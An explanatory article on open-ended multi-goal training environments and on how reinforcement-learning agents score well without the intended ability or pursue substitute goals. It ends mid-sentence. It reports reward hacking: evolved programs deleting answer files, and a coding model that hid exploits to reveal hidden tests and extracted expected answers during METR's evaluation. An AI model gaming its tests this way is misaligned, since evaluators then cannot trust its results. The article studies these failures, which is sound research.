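# Open-ended training environments with many goals, and why agents settle for simple solutions

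## What is an open-ended environment with many goals?

An open-ended environment with many goals is a simulated world for training or studying artificial agents. An agent in it has several goals at once, such as finding food, making tools and dealing with other agents. The world has no single final task, and there are always new things to learn. Researchers mostly train agents in such worlds by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. One reason for building rich worlds is that agents in simple ones often get the top score without learning the ability the designer intended.

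### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, which is a world with its own rules. At each step, the agent receives an observation, which may show only part of the environment's state (partial observability), and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed.

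An episode is one run, from a starting state to death, success or a time limit, and the return is the sum of the rewards in it. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, separate tasks that break naturally into episodes, such as plays of a game, from continuing tasks that have no natural end. For the latter they use a discounted return,

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots$$

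where the factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps late counts for a little over a third of its face value, which matters in any world where an agent must invest now to gain later.

A small example comes from MiniGrid, a library of grid worlds that the Farama Foundation maintains. The agent stands in a room of square tiles with the instruction "get to the green goal square". It can turn left, turn right or step forward. In the regular version, it always starts in the corner opposite the goal. The reward for success is 1 − 0.9 × (steps used ÷ steps allowed). Failure earns 0, according to Farama Foundation's *Four Rooms* page, which describes a related task with the same formula. If the limit is 100 steps, an agent that arrives after 20 gets 0.82 and one that takes 90 gets 0.19. An untrained agent moves more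 or less at random and occasionally reaches the green square by chance. The learning algorithm makes the actions that led there more likely, and shorter routes score better, so the agent's routes get shorter over many episodes.

A high return in this room shows that the agent gets from that corner to that square, but it doesn't show whether the agent has learned to look for green squares.

### Three meanings of "goal"

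People use "goal" here for three things and often confuse them. The first is the reward rule, a formula in the environment's code. The second is the designer's goal, which is what a person wants the agent to be able to do. The third is the goal that the trained agent seems to pursue, which an observer infers from its behaviour. Farama Foundation's beginner's tutorial, *Create a Custom Environment*, separates the first two by listing the skill (navigate efficiently to a target) on one line and the success condition (reach the target in the fewest steps) on another.

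Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, name the three levels and illustrate them with a robot that moves a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, which is for the robot to move the mug to its new place within a certain time without breaking anything. The design specification is the proxy the designer writes down, perhaps a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a wrong final position. The revealed specification is what the robot does in practice.

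The first gap is between the ideal and the design. An agent is reward hacking, or specification gaming, when it earns reward by meeting the letter of the rule while defeating its purpose. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) makes this gap measurable. Besides the reward that trains the agent, each of its small test worlds has a performance function, a score hidden from the agent that measures whether it behaved as its designers intended.

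A second gap can occur even when the reward rule is correct. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. During training, an expert agent visited the spheres in the correct order, and the learner found that following it earned reward. The researchers then replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The learner kept following and collecting negative reward, although it could observe that reward. They call this goal misgeneralisation: in a new setting, the agent keeps its skills but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. The companion paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), classes it as a failure of robustness, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both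 gaps can occur in the same system.

The spheres example also shows why it is careful to say that an agent "seems to pursue" a goal. During training, visiting the spheres in the right order and following the red agent produced the same path and the same return, so the training score could not show which goal the agent had learned. The difference appeared only when the environment changed.

### From one objective to several

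The reward rule for a single objective can be very short. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents MiniHack, a toolkit built on the dungeon game NetHack, as a sandbox for making varied tasks by procedural generation, in which an algorithm builds new worlds so that the agent cannot simply memorise one. According to MiniHack's *Reward Function* page, the agent by default receives +1 for reaching the staircase down, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise, with a 0.01 penalty for any step that does not advance the game clock, such as walking into a wall. A monster or a locked door matters to this agent only if it blocks the way to the stairs.

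Suppose instead that the agent loses a unit of food every ten steps and dies at zero. Berries grow by a river on one side of the map, and ore lies in a cave on the other. The agent must make a pickaxe before it can dig out the ore. A second agent eats from the same bushes. The best move from a given tile now depends on how hungry the agent is, what it carries and where the other agent is. A trip to the cave uses up food right away and may bring a benefit only later. Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, combines hunger, thirst, tools and hostile creatures in one small map in roughly this way.

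The demands on agents need not come from a reward formula. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a persistent grid world in which agents run by large language models move about, gather and exchange energy, communicate, reproduce, and write texts that remain after the agents die. The world has no preset objective, but scarce resources and limited lifespans put pressure on the agents.

Pursuing many goals at once differs from doing many tasks in turn. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning usually deals with tasks in turn. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) formally defines this kind of learning, with a reward function and a policy that both take as input the history so far and a goal g from a set G. The goal can come from the environment, another agent, or the agent itself. An agent might have to reach a red door in one episode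 and stack two blocks in the next. XLand, a large family of three-dimensional game worlds, trains agents across tasks in turn.

In the berry-and-cave world, eating and digging conflict within a single episode, and the agent must choose between them at every step without being told which to do. When a person switches the agent's tasks, the person makes that choice instead. A designer can combine the two approaches by generating a new survival world for every episode, but success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

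### What makes an environment open-ended

An environment can contain hunger, tools and rivals and still run out of new things for an agent to learn. According to *Causality in the human niche* (2025), a closed system can be complex, whereas an open-ended one allows true novelty and surprise. Researchers have had trouble making this intuition exact. Sigaud and colleagues report that more than 200 machine-learning papers used the term "open-ended learning" in 2022, but they found very few attempts to define it.

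Their own definition applies to processes, meaning anything that generates tokens over time. A token can be a behaviour, a goal, a reward function or a whole learning problem. An observer considers a process open-ended if, for any time t, there is a later time t′ at which it generates a token that is new to that observer. The number of distinct tokens must therefore grow without limit, so a world with a finite number of goals does not meet the definition, however many it has.

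Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge that the definition includes some uninteresting cases. For a naive observer, the goal "count to N" qualifies if N keeps increasing, and so does a robot that must travel at speeds ever closer to its maximum. They suggest using more demanding observers, or a second-order version of the definition in which the process keeps generating new kinds of goal, each with its own goals inside it. They consider the main limitation to be that the definition doesn't require the agent to get better at anything.

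Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, add a second condition. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which might be aircraft designs or successive versions of a game-playing policy. An observer who has seen the first t of them tries to predict the one at a later time T, and ℓ(t, T) is the error. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both novel and learnable:

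- Novel: for every t and every T > t there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. For an observer who stops learning at time t, there is always something further ahead that is harder to predict.
- Learnable: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the history makes any given future artifact easier to predict.

A television that shows random noise fails the first test, because the observer soon learns the distribution of the noise and after that nothing gets harder to predict. If the television instead switches at intervals to an arbitrary new distribution, it fails the second test, because the earlier distributions give no information about the next one. The observer's knowledge matters as much as the system. A mouse can learn nothing from a stream of new aircraft designs, and a superintelligent alien may find nothing new in them, but a student of aerospace engineering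 can learn from them and find something new.

Both definitions make open-endedness relative to an observer, but they differ on what counts as new. Sigaud and colleagues leave that to the observer's judgement. Hughes and colleagues tie it to prediction error, which rules out the counting example, because an observer who has worked out the rule can predict the next number. The first definition uses an infinite horizon, while the second also has a finite version. Hughes and colleagues apply the finite version to AdA, an agent trained on some 25 billion task variants in a successor to XLand, and judge it open-ended for about one month of training, after which novelty starts to level off. If the tasks are the tokens, AdA fails the strict infinite-horizon test from the start, since 25 billion is finite. The finite version looks more useful for engineered worlds because it addresses how long a system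 stays open-ended rather than only whether it is open-ended.

In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without learning anything that improves its performance. They ask how much an agent must know to do well, and they define a "bit-equivalent" for a reward level ρ.

$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)] \ge \rho} I(\theta; A),$$

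the least information about the unknown facts θ of the environment that suffices to choose an action A with an average reward of at least ρ. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make this quantity, averaged over time, grow in proportion to time. With eight levers to choose from it can never exceed three bits, because three bits are enough to name the best lever. Zhu and Van Roy prove their results only for bandits, problems in which each action pays off at once and changes nothing for the next, so the theory does not yet reach a world with hunger or tools. It does isolate something that reward figures hide: a high return may require very little knowledge of the world.

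People who build training environments mostly use the term more loosely than any of these definitions. They mean an environment where there is always something new to learn and no single final task.

### A short history

Sigaud and colleagues trace the term "open-ended", as applied to intelligent machines, to a 1969 article by A. V. Reader, who argued that human intellect can master an endless range of tasks and that a machine able to pass for it must be open-ended too. The idea took hold in the 1990s in artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce the processes of living things in software. In worlds such as PolyWorld, populations of simulated creatures evolved under pressure to survive and breed. But most evolutionary algorithms settled into a fixed point or a repeating cycle, and researchers spent years asking under what conditions evolution keeps producing new forms. Reinforcement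 learning researchers in the 2010s had a narrower focus and tested their agents on single games, first Atari titles, then Go in 2016, then StarCraft II and Dota 2 in 2019. AlphaGo, the Go program, was confined to one board game, but it was open-ended for human observers by Hughes and colleagues' definition, because it kept finding winning policies that experts had not foreseen and could learn from.

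From about 2019, researchers turned their attention back to the worlds. POET, published that year, evolved obstacle courses together with the agents that had to cross them, and moved agents between courses so that a skill from one could unlock another. Hughes and colleagues expect it to level off once agents can solve every terrain its settings can describe. XLand followed in 2021, and in 2023 Voyager used a language model to set its own tasks in Minecraft and store the skills it had verified. Researchers soon built simulated societies of language-model agents, though *TerraLingua* criticises the best-known early ones for static surroundings without scarcity. In TerraLingua's own simulation, novelty accumulates mainly in the texts that agents leave behind, because the parameters of such models are typically frozen. The paper reports cooperative norms, division of labour and attempts at governance.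 These findings rest largely on a second language-model system's interpretation of the logs. They describe what a population of already trained models did, and do not show that a rich world taught an agent anything.

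## How can an agent succeed without the ability a task was built to test?

A training algorithm compares policies by the returns they earn. If a policy that ignores its observations earns as much as the best policy that uses them, the reward gives no lasting incentive to use them. A full score then doesn't show which kind of policy the agent has learned. The same is true of memory and any other ability a designer hopes to train.

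### When two policies earn the same return

Let Π be the set of all policies that can use everything an agent has observed, and let Π₀ be a smaller set of policies that lack some ability. The smaller set might contain only blind policies, which control engineers call open-loop. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (2026) defines a policy as open-loop if its actions do not depend on the history of observations, which amounts to fixing the whole sequence of actions before the run begins. Other choices for Π₀ are memoryless policies, which use only the current observation, and linear policies, which multiply the numbers in the current observation by fixed weights and add up the results. If J(π) is the expected return of a policy π, then the gap

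$$\Delta = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi) - \max_{\pi \in \Pi_0} J(\pi)$$

measures what the missing ability is worth in a given task. It is never negative, because every policy in Π₀ also belongs to Π.

If Δ is zero, the best policies in the two sets earn the same return. An agent may still learn the ability, perhaps because it speeds up early training, but it doesn't need the ability to earn the highest return. If Δ is positive, an agent whose average return is above the best return in Π₀ must be using the ability. A lower average doesn't show whether the agent uses it.

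An agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a 5-by-5 grid, moves one cell at a time and succeeds when it steps onto the food. The designer wants it to learn to find food by sight. If the food is always in the top-right corner, moving four cells right and four cells up succeeds every time. An agent can learn that route without looking, so the gap in success rate between an agent that uses sight and one that doesn't is zero.

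Suppose the designer places the food at random in one of the other 24 cells. The same eight moves cross eight of those cells, so they succeed a third of the time. No other blind sequence does better, because eight moves can reach at most eight new cells. With a limit of eight moves, an agent that sees the food always succeeds, because it can reach any cell in time. The gap between the two success rates is two thirds.

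If the designer allows 24 moves, however, a blind agent can always succeed by sweeping the grid row by row until it has crossed every cell. With a limit of T moves, the best blind policy succeeds with probability T/24, which is 50% at 12 moves and 67% at 16. Random placement is enough to defeat a memorised route, but defeating the sweep also requires a tight move limit. If the limit is too tight, sighted agents fail too. With four moves they can reach only 14 of the 24 cells, and the gap between sighted and blind success rates falls from 67 percentage points to 42.

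A reward for speed also gives the sighted agent some advantage. Under the MiniGrid reward formula, with 24 moves allowed, the sighted agent averages 0.84 and the sweeping agent 0.53. Success rates alone would not show this difference, because both agents find the food in every episode.

In larger worlds, where nobody can count the cells, researchers estimate the gap by training an agent without the sense or memory that the task is supposed to need. They keep the rest of the training the same and compare its score with a normal agent's. *POPGym* (Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues, 2023), a library of tasks with partial observability, includes two baseline agents without memory, one of which has a clock. These agents do about as well as agents with memory in some maze tasks, because an agent can cover a simple maze by following the wall, without remembering where it has been.

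If an agent trained without the ability succeeds, its policy proves that the task doesn't need the ability. Failure is weaker evidence, because training may have missed a policy that would succeed. The agent's score is therefore only a lower bound on the best score possible without the ability. This test also doesn't check which goal an agent pursues, and an agent that has the ability can still pursue the wrong one, as in goal misgeneralisation.

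### Memorised play in fixed worlds

In a world with a fixed starting state and no chance events, the gap between the best blind policy and the best sighted policy is always zero. A blind policy can replay the actions from the best run that any sighted policy can produce, which takes it through the same states and earns the same return.

Atari games provide an early example. The Atari 2600 console had no source of randomness, and the Arcade Learning Environment, the software that lets agents play its games, originally added none and started each game in the same state. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) tests a program called the Brute, which was designed to exploit this predictability. The Brute stores every history of play it has seen in a tree and follows the best one, occasionally taking a random action to search for something better. In an earlier comparison under a different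 protocol, it had outperformed the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

The paper proposes "sticky actions" to disrupt the memorised sequences. At each step, with probability 0.25, the environment repeats the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one. A sequence with ten changes of action then runs exactly as memorised only about 6% of the time. The table compares the Brute with DQN, a neural network that learns to estimate the value of each action from the screen. The scores are averages over the last 100 episodes of training.

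| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without randomness, the Brute beat DQN on two games by memorising. With sticky actions, its scores collapsed on every game, while DQN's hardly changed. The Brute's success therefore showed that memorising could work in those games, not that every agent with a good Atari score had memorised its moves. But DQN might still memorise when trained without randomness. The researchers repeated the training with sticky actions, so their results show only that DQN can do well without a fixed world. Evolved agents did memorise in a fixed world, as Hausknecht and Stone found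 in 2015. Agents evolved without randomness did much worse once mild randomness appeared, while agents evolved with some randomness held up better.

Random starting states alone would not have been enough, because the environment is still deterministic after the start and an agent can exploit a perfectly timed sequence of actions. Later work adopted the stronger remedy of sticky actions. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), for instance, uses them in all its experiments, with a 0.25 probability of repeating the previous action at each step.

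Simulated walking tasks raised similar doubts about a different ability. Researchers had trained multi-layer neural networks to make simulated bodies run in MuJoCo, a physics engine, and many assumed that running required such networks. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trained linear policies instead. Their linear policy scored 6,440 on the humanoid, against 6,482 for a neural network, and 3,651 on a one-legged hopper, against 3,668. The gap was larger on the cheetah, where the linear policy scored 4,149 against 4,800.

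Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, went further and found good linear policies with a very simple learning method. Their program nudges the weights in a random direction and its opposite, runs both versions, and moves the weights towards the better one. It does this for many directions at a time. The best humanoid policies averaged a reward of over 11,500, the highest reported at the time.

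A linear policy still reads the positions and speeds of the joints. The controller that Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) describe in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* reads nothing. Each joint follows a wave,

$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i) + b_i,$$

where q is the desired position of joint i. A search program tunes the size a, the timing φ and the offset b of each wave, and two speeds that all the joints share. That comes to about a dozen numbers per body. On the swimmer task this controller scored 356, against 240 for SAC, a strong deep reinforcement learning algorithm. On the cheetah it scored 2,400 against 10,538, and on the four-legged ant 1,235 against 4,514.

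A high score on the swimmer therefore gives no evidence that an agent uses its sensors, while a cheetah score of 10,000 very probably does. The cheetah score isn't conclusive because nobody knows how high the wave controller could score with more search. When Raffin and colleagues tripled the search budget, its cheetah score rose from 2,400 to 4,003. The controller also relies on some feedback, because a standard low-level mechanism reads each joint's actual position to turn the desired position into a torque. Raffin and colleagues count this mechanism as part of the environment, since real robots usually come with one.

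Simple controllers do well partly because the benchmark tasks start from a narrow set of states. According to Rajeswaran and colleagues, the simulated walker begins upright and close to its normal gait. After training, even a small push can make it fall, and it can't get up again. When they started some episodes with the walker lying on the ground, a linear policy learned to get up and move forward, but it walked less efficiently than richer policies. On the original task, there had been little difference between them. Even with the varied starts, a policy with 500 fixed random features and a single trained layer beat a multi-layer network.

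Sometimes the more complex solution is the fragile one, though. On a real four-legged robot, the wave controller walked at 0.36 metres per second and the SAC policy at 0.04, although SAC had been faster in simulation. The SAC policy sent the motors commands that were too jerky for them to follow well. But random pushes made the wave controller perform worse in simulation, and by design it can't recover from a fall.

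### StarCraft battles without sight

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), introduced in 2019, became perhaps the most popular test of cooperation between learning agents. Each agent controls one unit in a small battle against the game's built-in AI. Winning takes tactics such as focusing fire on one enemy at a time, or kiting, which means drawing an enemy into a chase while staying out of its reach. Each unit sees only what is near it, so the battles appeared to test whether agents can cooperate with incomplete information. But on each map, the same units started from the same positions in every episode.

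In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained blind teams on these maps. Each agent received only its identity number and the current timestep, so it could do little more than learn a schedule of actions. They used two leading algorithms: MAPPO, which adjusts the policies directly, and QMIX, which learns to estimate the value of the team's joint action. They compared the blind teams with normal teams, which could see.

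The blind teams did worse overall, but the difference varied greatly from map to map. On 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane, the blind MAPPO teams matched the sighted ones. (The names list the units, so 2s3z has two stalkers and three zealots on each side.) On 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m, blind teams won often, but sighted teams won clearly more often. On 2c_vs_64zg, the blind MAPPO team learned nothing, but the blind QMIX team did well. If Ellis and colleagues had tested only MAPPO, that map would have seemed to require sight.

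The four maps where neither algorithm produced a good blind policy were 3s5z_vs_3s6z, 6h_vs_8z, 5m_vs_6m and corridor. In corridor, six zealots have to block a narrow passage against 24 zerglings. These failures are weaker evidence than the successes, since a blind solution may exist that the training didn't find.

The blind MAPPO teams still received a little information about the battle. SMAC gives each agent a list of its available actions, and an attack on an enemy appears there only when that enemy is within range. Part of the teams' success may depend on this list.

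In a second test, Ellis and colleagues examined what sighted teams had learned. They recorded thousands of battles fought by trained QMIX teams, along with the teams' value estimates, and then trained a new network to reproduce those estimates with some or all of the features of the battle blanked out. Even when every feature was blanked and the network had only the timestep, its typical error stayed below 12% of the average value on every tested map except 5m_vs_6m. So a team's estimate of how well it would do depended mostly on how far into the battle it was. This is consistent with the blind teams' win rates, but it doesn't prove that the sighted teams ignored the enemy, because a small difference in value can decide which action is best.

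SMACv2 addresses this problem with three changes. It gives units roughly their true sight and attack ranges from the game, whereas SMAC gave every unit type the same ranges. It also draws unit types at random for each episode. Finally, it randomizes starting positions, either placing the enemies as a mirror image of the allies on the other side of the map or placing the allies in the centre and the enemies along the four diagonals. An agent's unit type and starting position therefore can't be predicted before an episode. Procgen, a set of single-player games, uses procedural generation in the same way.

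Blind teams learned no good policy on any SMACv2 map, including those where sighted teams won often. The failure alone would prove little, but the sighted teams learned within the same training budget, and the randomness gives a clear reason why a fixed schedule should fail. The masking test also suggests that SMACv2 depends more on what agents observe, since blanking out the battle raised the error by at most 7% of the average value on SMAC but by at least 12% on the five-unit SMACv2 maps.

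A task can require agents to observe their surroundings without requiring them to rely on their teammates. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability "meaningful" only if one agent sees something relevant to another's choice that the other doesn't know and can't work out alone. In SMAC, units see so far that they mostly have the same information. An optional, harder version of SMACv2 therefore hides enemies. The first ally to spot an enemy sees it normally, but each of the others can see it only with probability p, even at close range. This version also removes the list of available attacks. Teams came close to solving some maps when p = 1 but struggled to reach even modest win rates when p = 0, so the missing information mattered.

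### Newer benchmarks and the agents trained on them

A successful blind policy reveals a weakness in the task, but finding out whether sighted agents have taken the same shortcut requires testing the agents themselves. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, using a small prediction game. At each step, four agents act simultaneously. Each chooses an action and predicts what the others will choose, and the team earns reward for correct predictions. An agent normally sees what its two neighbours did on the previous step.

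Sighted agents scored 9.97 with memory and 9.59 without it. Blind agents, which had no observations and no clock, scored 8.94 with a memory network and 9.23 without one. The blind agents could score this well because the agents trained together and settled on simple, repeated habits, which made their partners easy to predict.

Tessera and colleagues then replaced two of the four agents with programs that followed fixed rules. Scores fell to between 4.0 and 4.8 for every type of agent. The sighted agents' scores fell about as far as the blind ones', so being able to see did little to help them cope with the change. There is direct evidence in this game, unlike with DQN on Atari, that agents with full use of their senses learned the shortcut.

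The problem in the first version was the game rather than the learning method, since the same networks could do better when the task required it. In a third experiment, two learning agents trained from the start with two partners that repeated cycles of actions. The partners began each episode at a random point in the cycle, so a prearranged habit no longer worked. Agents with memory learned to recognise the cycles, memoryless agents did worse, and blind agents failed.

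In a later, larger audit, *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained agents with and without memory on 37 cooperative scenarios, with ten repetitions of each. They counted memory as useful only if it reliably raised scores and the agents' actions depended on the past in ways the current observation didn't explain. They also measured whether one agent's information helped predict a teammate's actions after accounting for what the teammate had seen.

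| Group of scenarios | Memory is useful | A teammate's information helps prediction |
|---|---|---|
| MPE (simple particles that move and signal) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX (a remake of SMAC), original maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, maps in the style of SMACv2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax (robot bodies with several agents in control) | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi (a card game) | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
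| Overcooked V1 (cooking together in a kitchen) | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Memory was useful in 16 of the 37 scenarios. Agents' actions depended on the past to some degree in all 37, so an agent can use its memory without needing it. The earlier paper found that agents with no observations still earned more than trivial returns in several versions of the MaBrax task.

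The 43% figure makes the benchmarks look a little worse than they are, because it includes five Overcooked V1 kitchens where agents can see everything and memory shouldn't be expected to help. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and have to draw inferences from clues, yet memory brought no reliable gain. Tessera and colleagues report that the algorithms failed to use memory well in this game. The policy-class argument concerns the best return each kind of policy can reach, whereas the audit compares what two standard algorithms learned. Equal scores in the audit can therefore mean either that memory is unnecessary or that neither agent learned to play well.

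The audit also suggests that the random teams and positions SMACv2 added as a fix may not have made agents depend more on one another. A teammate's information helped prediction on two thirds of the maps in both the old style and the new. Only three maps were in the new style, though, so the evidence is thin.

It is more puzzling that memory helped on all nine of the original-style maps, because Ellis and colleagues had found that blind teams could match sighted ones on several SMAC maps. SMAX is a remake, so the battles may differ. Another possible explanation is that Ellis and colleagues gave their blind teams a clock. An agent with memory can count steps and so play out a memorised schedule, which a memoryless agent without a clock can't do. The gain from memory would then come from keeping time rather than from remembering the enemy. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement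 Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) selects tasks on which memory raises scores, so the same ambiguity could arise there. Testing an agent with a clock and no memory, like the one in POPGym, would help to separate the effect of keeping time from that of remembering the enemy.

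## Why do agents settle for an easier goal than the one intended?

The blind StarCraft teams won battles, as their designers intended. Other agents are skilled but pursue the wrong goal. For example, a simulated creature falls over when it should walk, or a game character runs past the coin it should collect. At least three mechanisms can cause this. The reward rule may reward behaviour the designer didn't want. An easier goal may coincide with the intended one throughout training. Or the easier goal may earn reward sooner, while the agent is still bad at the harder one.

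### Reward rules that pay for something else

Many of the clearest cases of reward hacking come from digital evolution. A digital evolution program keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each with a fitness function, copies the best with random changes, and repeats. The fitness function has the same role as reward in reinforcement learning. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of experiments that surprised the people who ran them.

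In the early 1990s, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk. Each creature was a set of connected blocks with a small neural network driving its joints, and its fitness was its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some with a somersault that kept them moving a little longer. A tall body starts with potential energy, and falling turns that energy into speed without any coordination of the joints. Sims prevented this by letting each creature settle before he began measuring its speed.

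A better rule can leave another loophole open. A researcher named Krcah later bred creatures to jump, and at first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some were motionless towers. He then scored them by the height reached by whichever block had started nearest the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long thin pole, which kicked off and fell head first so that the foot swung up into the air. By this measure, they improved on earlier jumps almost tenfold.

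GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving their code, scored each candidate repair by the number of tests it passed. The tests for one sorting program checked whether the numbers in its output were in order. GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, one candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, after which every candidate got full marks.

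The flaw can also lie in the environment rather than the score. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted neural networks to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. Networks with hardly any connections did well while ignoring most of what they sensed. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could decide whether to eat by reversing its last reward. Putting the objects in random order solved the problem.

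Once PolyWorld's populations could sustain themselves, it had no reward formula to misstate. Creatures spent energy on everything they did, regained it by eating, and bred if they lived long enough. Some, which the designer called "indolent cannibals", stayed close to their parents and offspring, and they mated, fought, killed and ate one another on the spot. In early versions, parents gave none of their own energy to their young, so every birth added energy to the world. Once parents had to give up some of their own, the behaviour shrank to occasional flare-ups. Such groups still formed when the designer removed the food that dead bodies left behind, and he concluded that the creatures gained mainly from having mates nearby. Cannibalism was therefore probably not what kept them together, although the story is often retold as one of parents living off offspring they produced in order to eat.

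Lehman and colleagues picked their accounts from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the accounts can't show how common such failures are. The researchers judge, from experience rather than measurement, that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than achieving the desired outcome. Agents trained by reinforcement learning do similar things, including some that exploited the simulated physics of a hide-and-seek game.

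Language models that write software now have the same problem on a larger scale. In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's news article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

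| How METR treats a cheating attempt | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, which nobody knows. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, and leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measure of the model's ability. It adds that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Testing a finished model also doesn't show what in its training led to the cheating.

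### Two goals with the same training score

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game, to test whether agents can handle levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left and must avoid deadly obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. The game generates its levels procedurally, but in all of them, the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of going right lead to much the same moves.

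Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels of this kind and then tested them with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. This was goal misgeneralisation, as in the coloured-spheres experiment.

A raw count of coins would have hidden much of this, since a character running right bumps into many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels. The estimated baseline for collecting the coin merely in passing was 55.50%. The small difference may mean only that the agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

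When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents pursued it far more reliably, and more randomisation helped further. By a rough calculation, the 2% gave agents only a weak signal to pursue the coin. An agent that ignores the coin but always reaches the end would collect every coin in the ordinary levels and, going by the baseline above, about 55.5% of coins in the random ones. It would therefore miss only 0.02 × 0.445, or about 0.9%, of all coins. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level, and found that agents could then cope with coins placed anywhere.

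The amount of variation an agent needs in training to learn the intended goal differs between environments, however. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in mazes where it was always in the upper right corner, and the agent went to that corner even when they moved the cheese. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner. As the region grew, the agent got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

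It is also hard to predict which substitute goal an agent will learn. In another maze, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random place. When they then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time, though nothing in the training reward favoured colour over shape.

The training method uses one component to choose actions and another to estimate how much reward is still to come. In CoinRun, the estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and whether there was a coin made no discernible difference to it. The researchers made the wall passable. If the action-choosing component had also been aiming for the wall, the agent would have stopped there, but it ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. One component had learned to assign a high value to the wall and the other had learned to move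 right, so it's hard to say that the agent as a whole had a single goal.

A poor test score can also come from plain incompetence, and Langosco and colleagues give a definition that separates the two. Let τ be the path an agent takes in the changed environment. They compare two probabilities:

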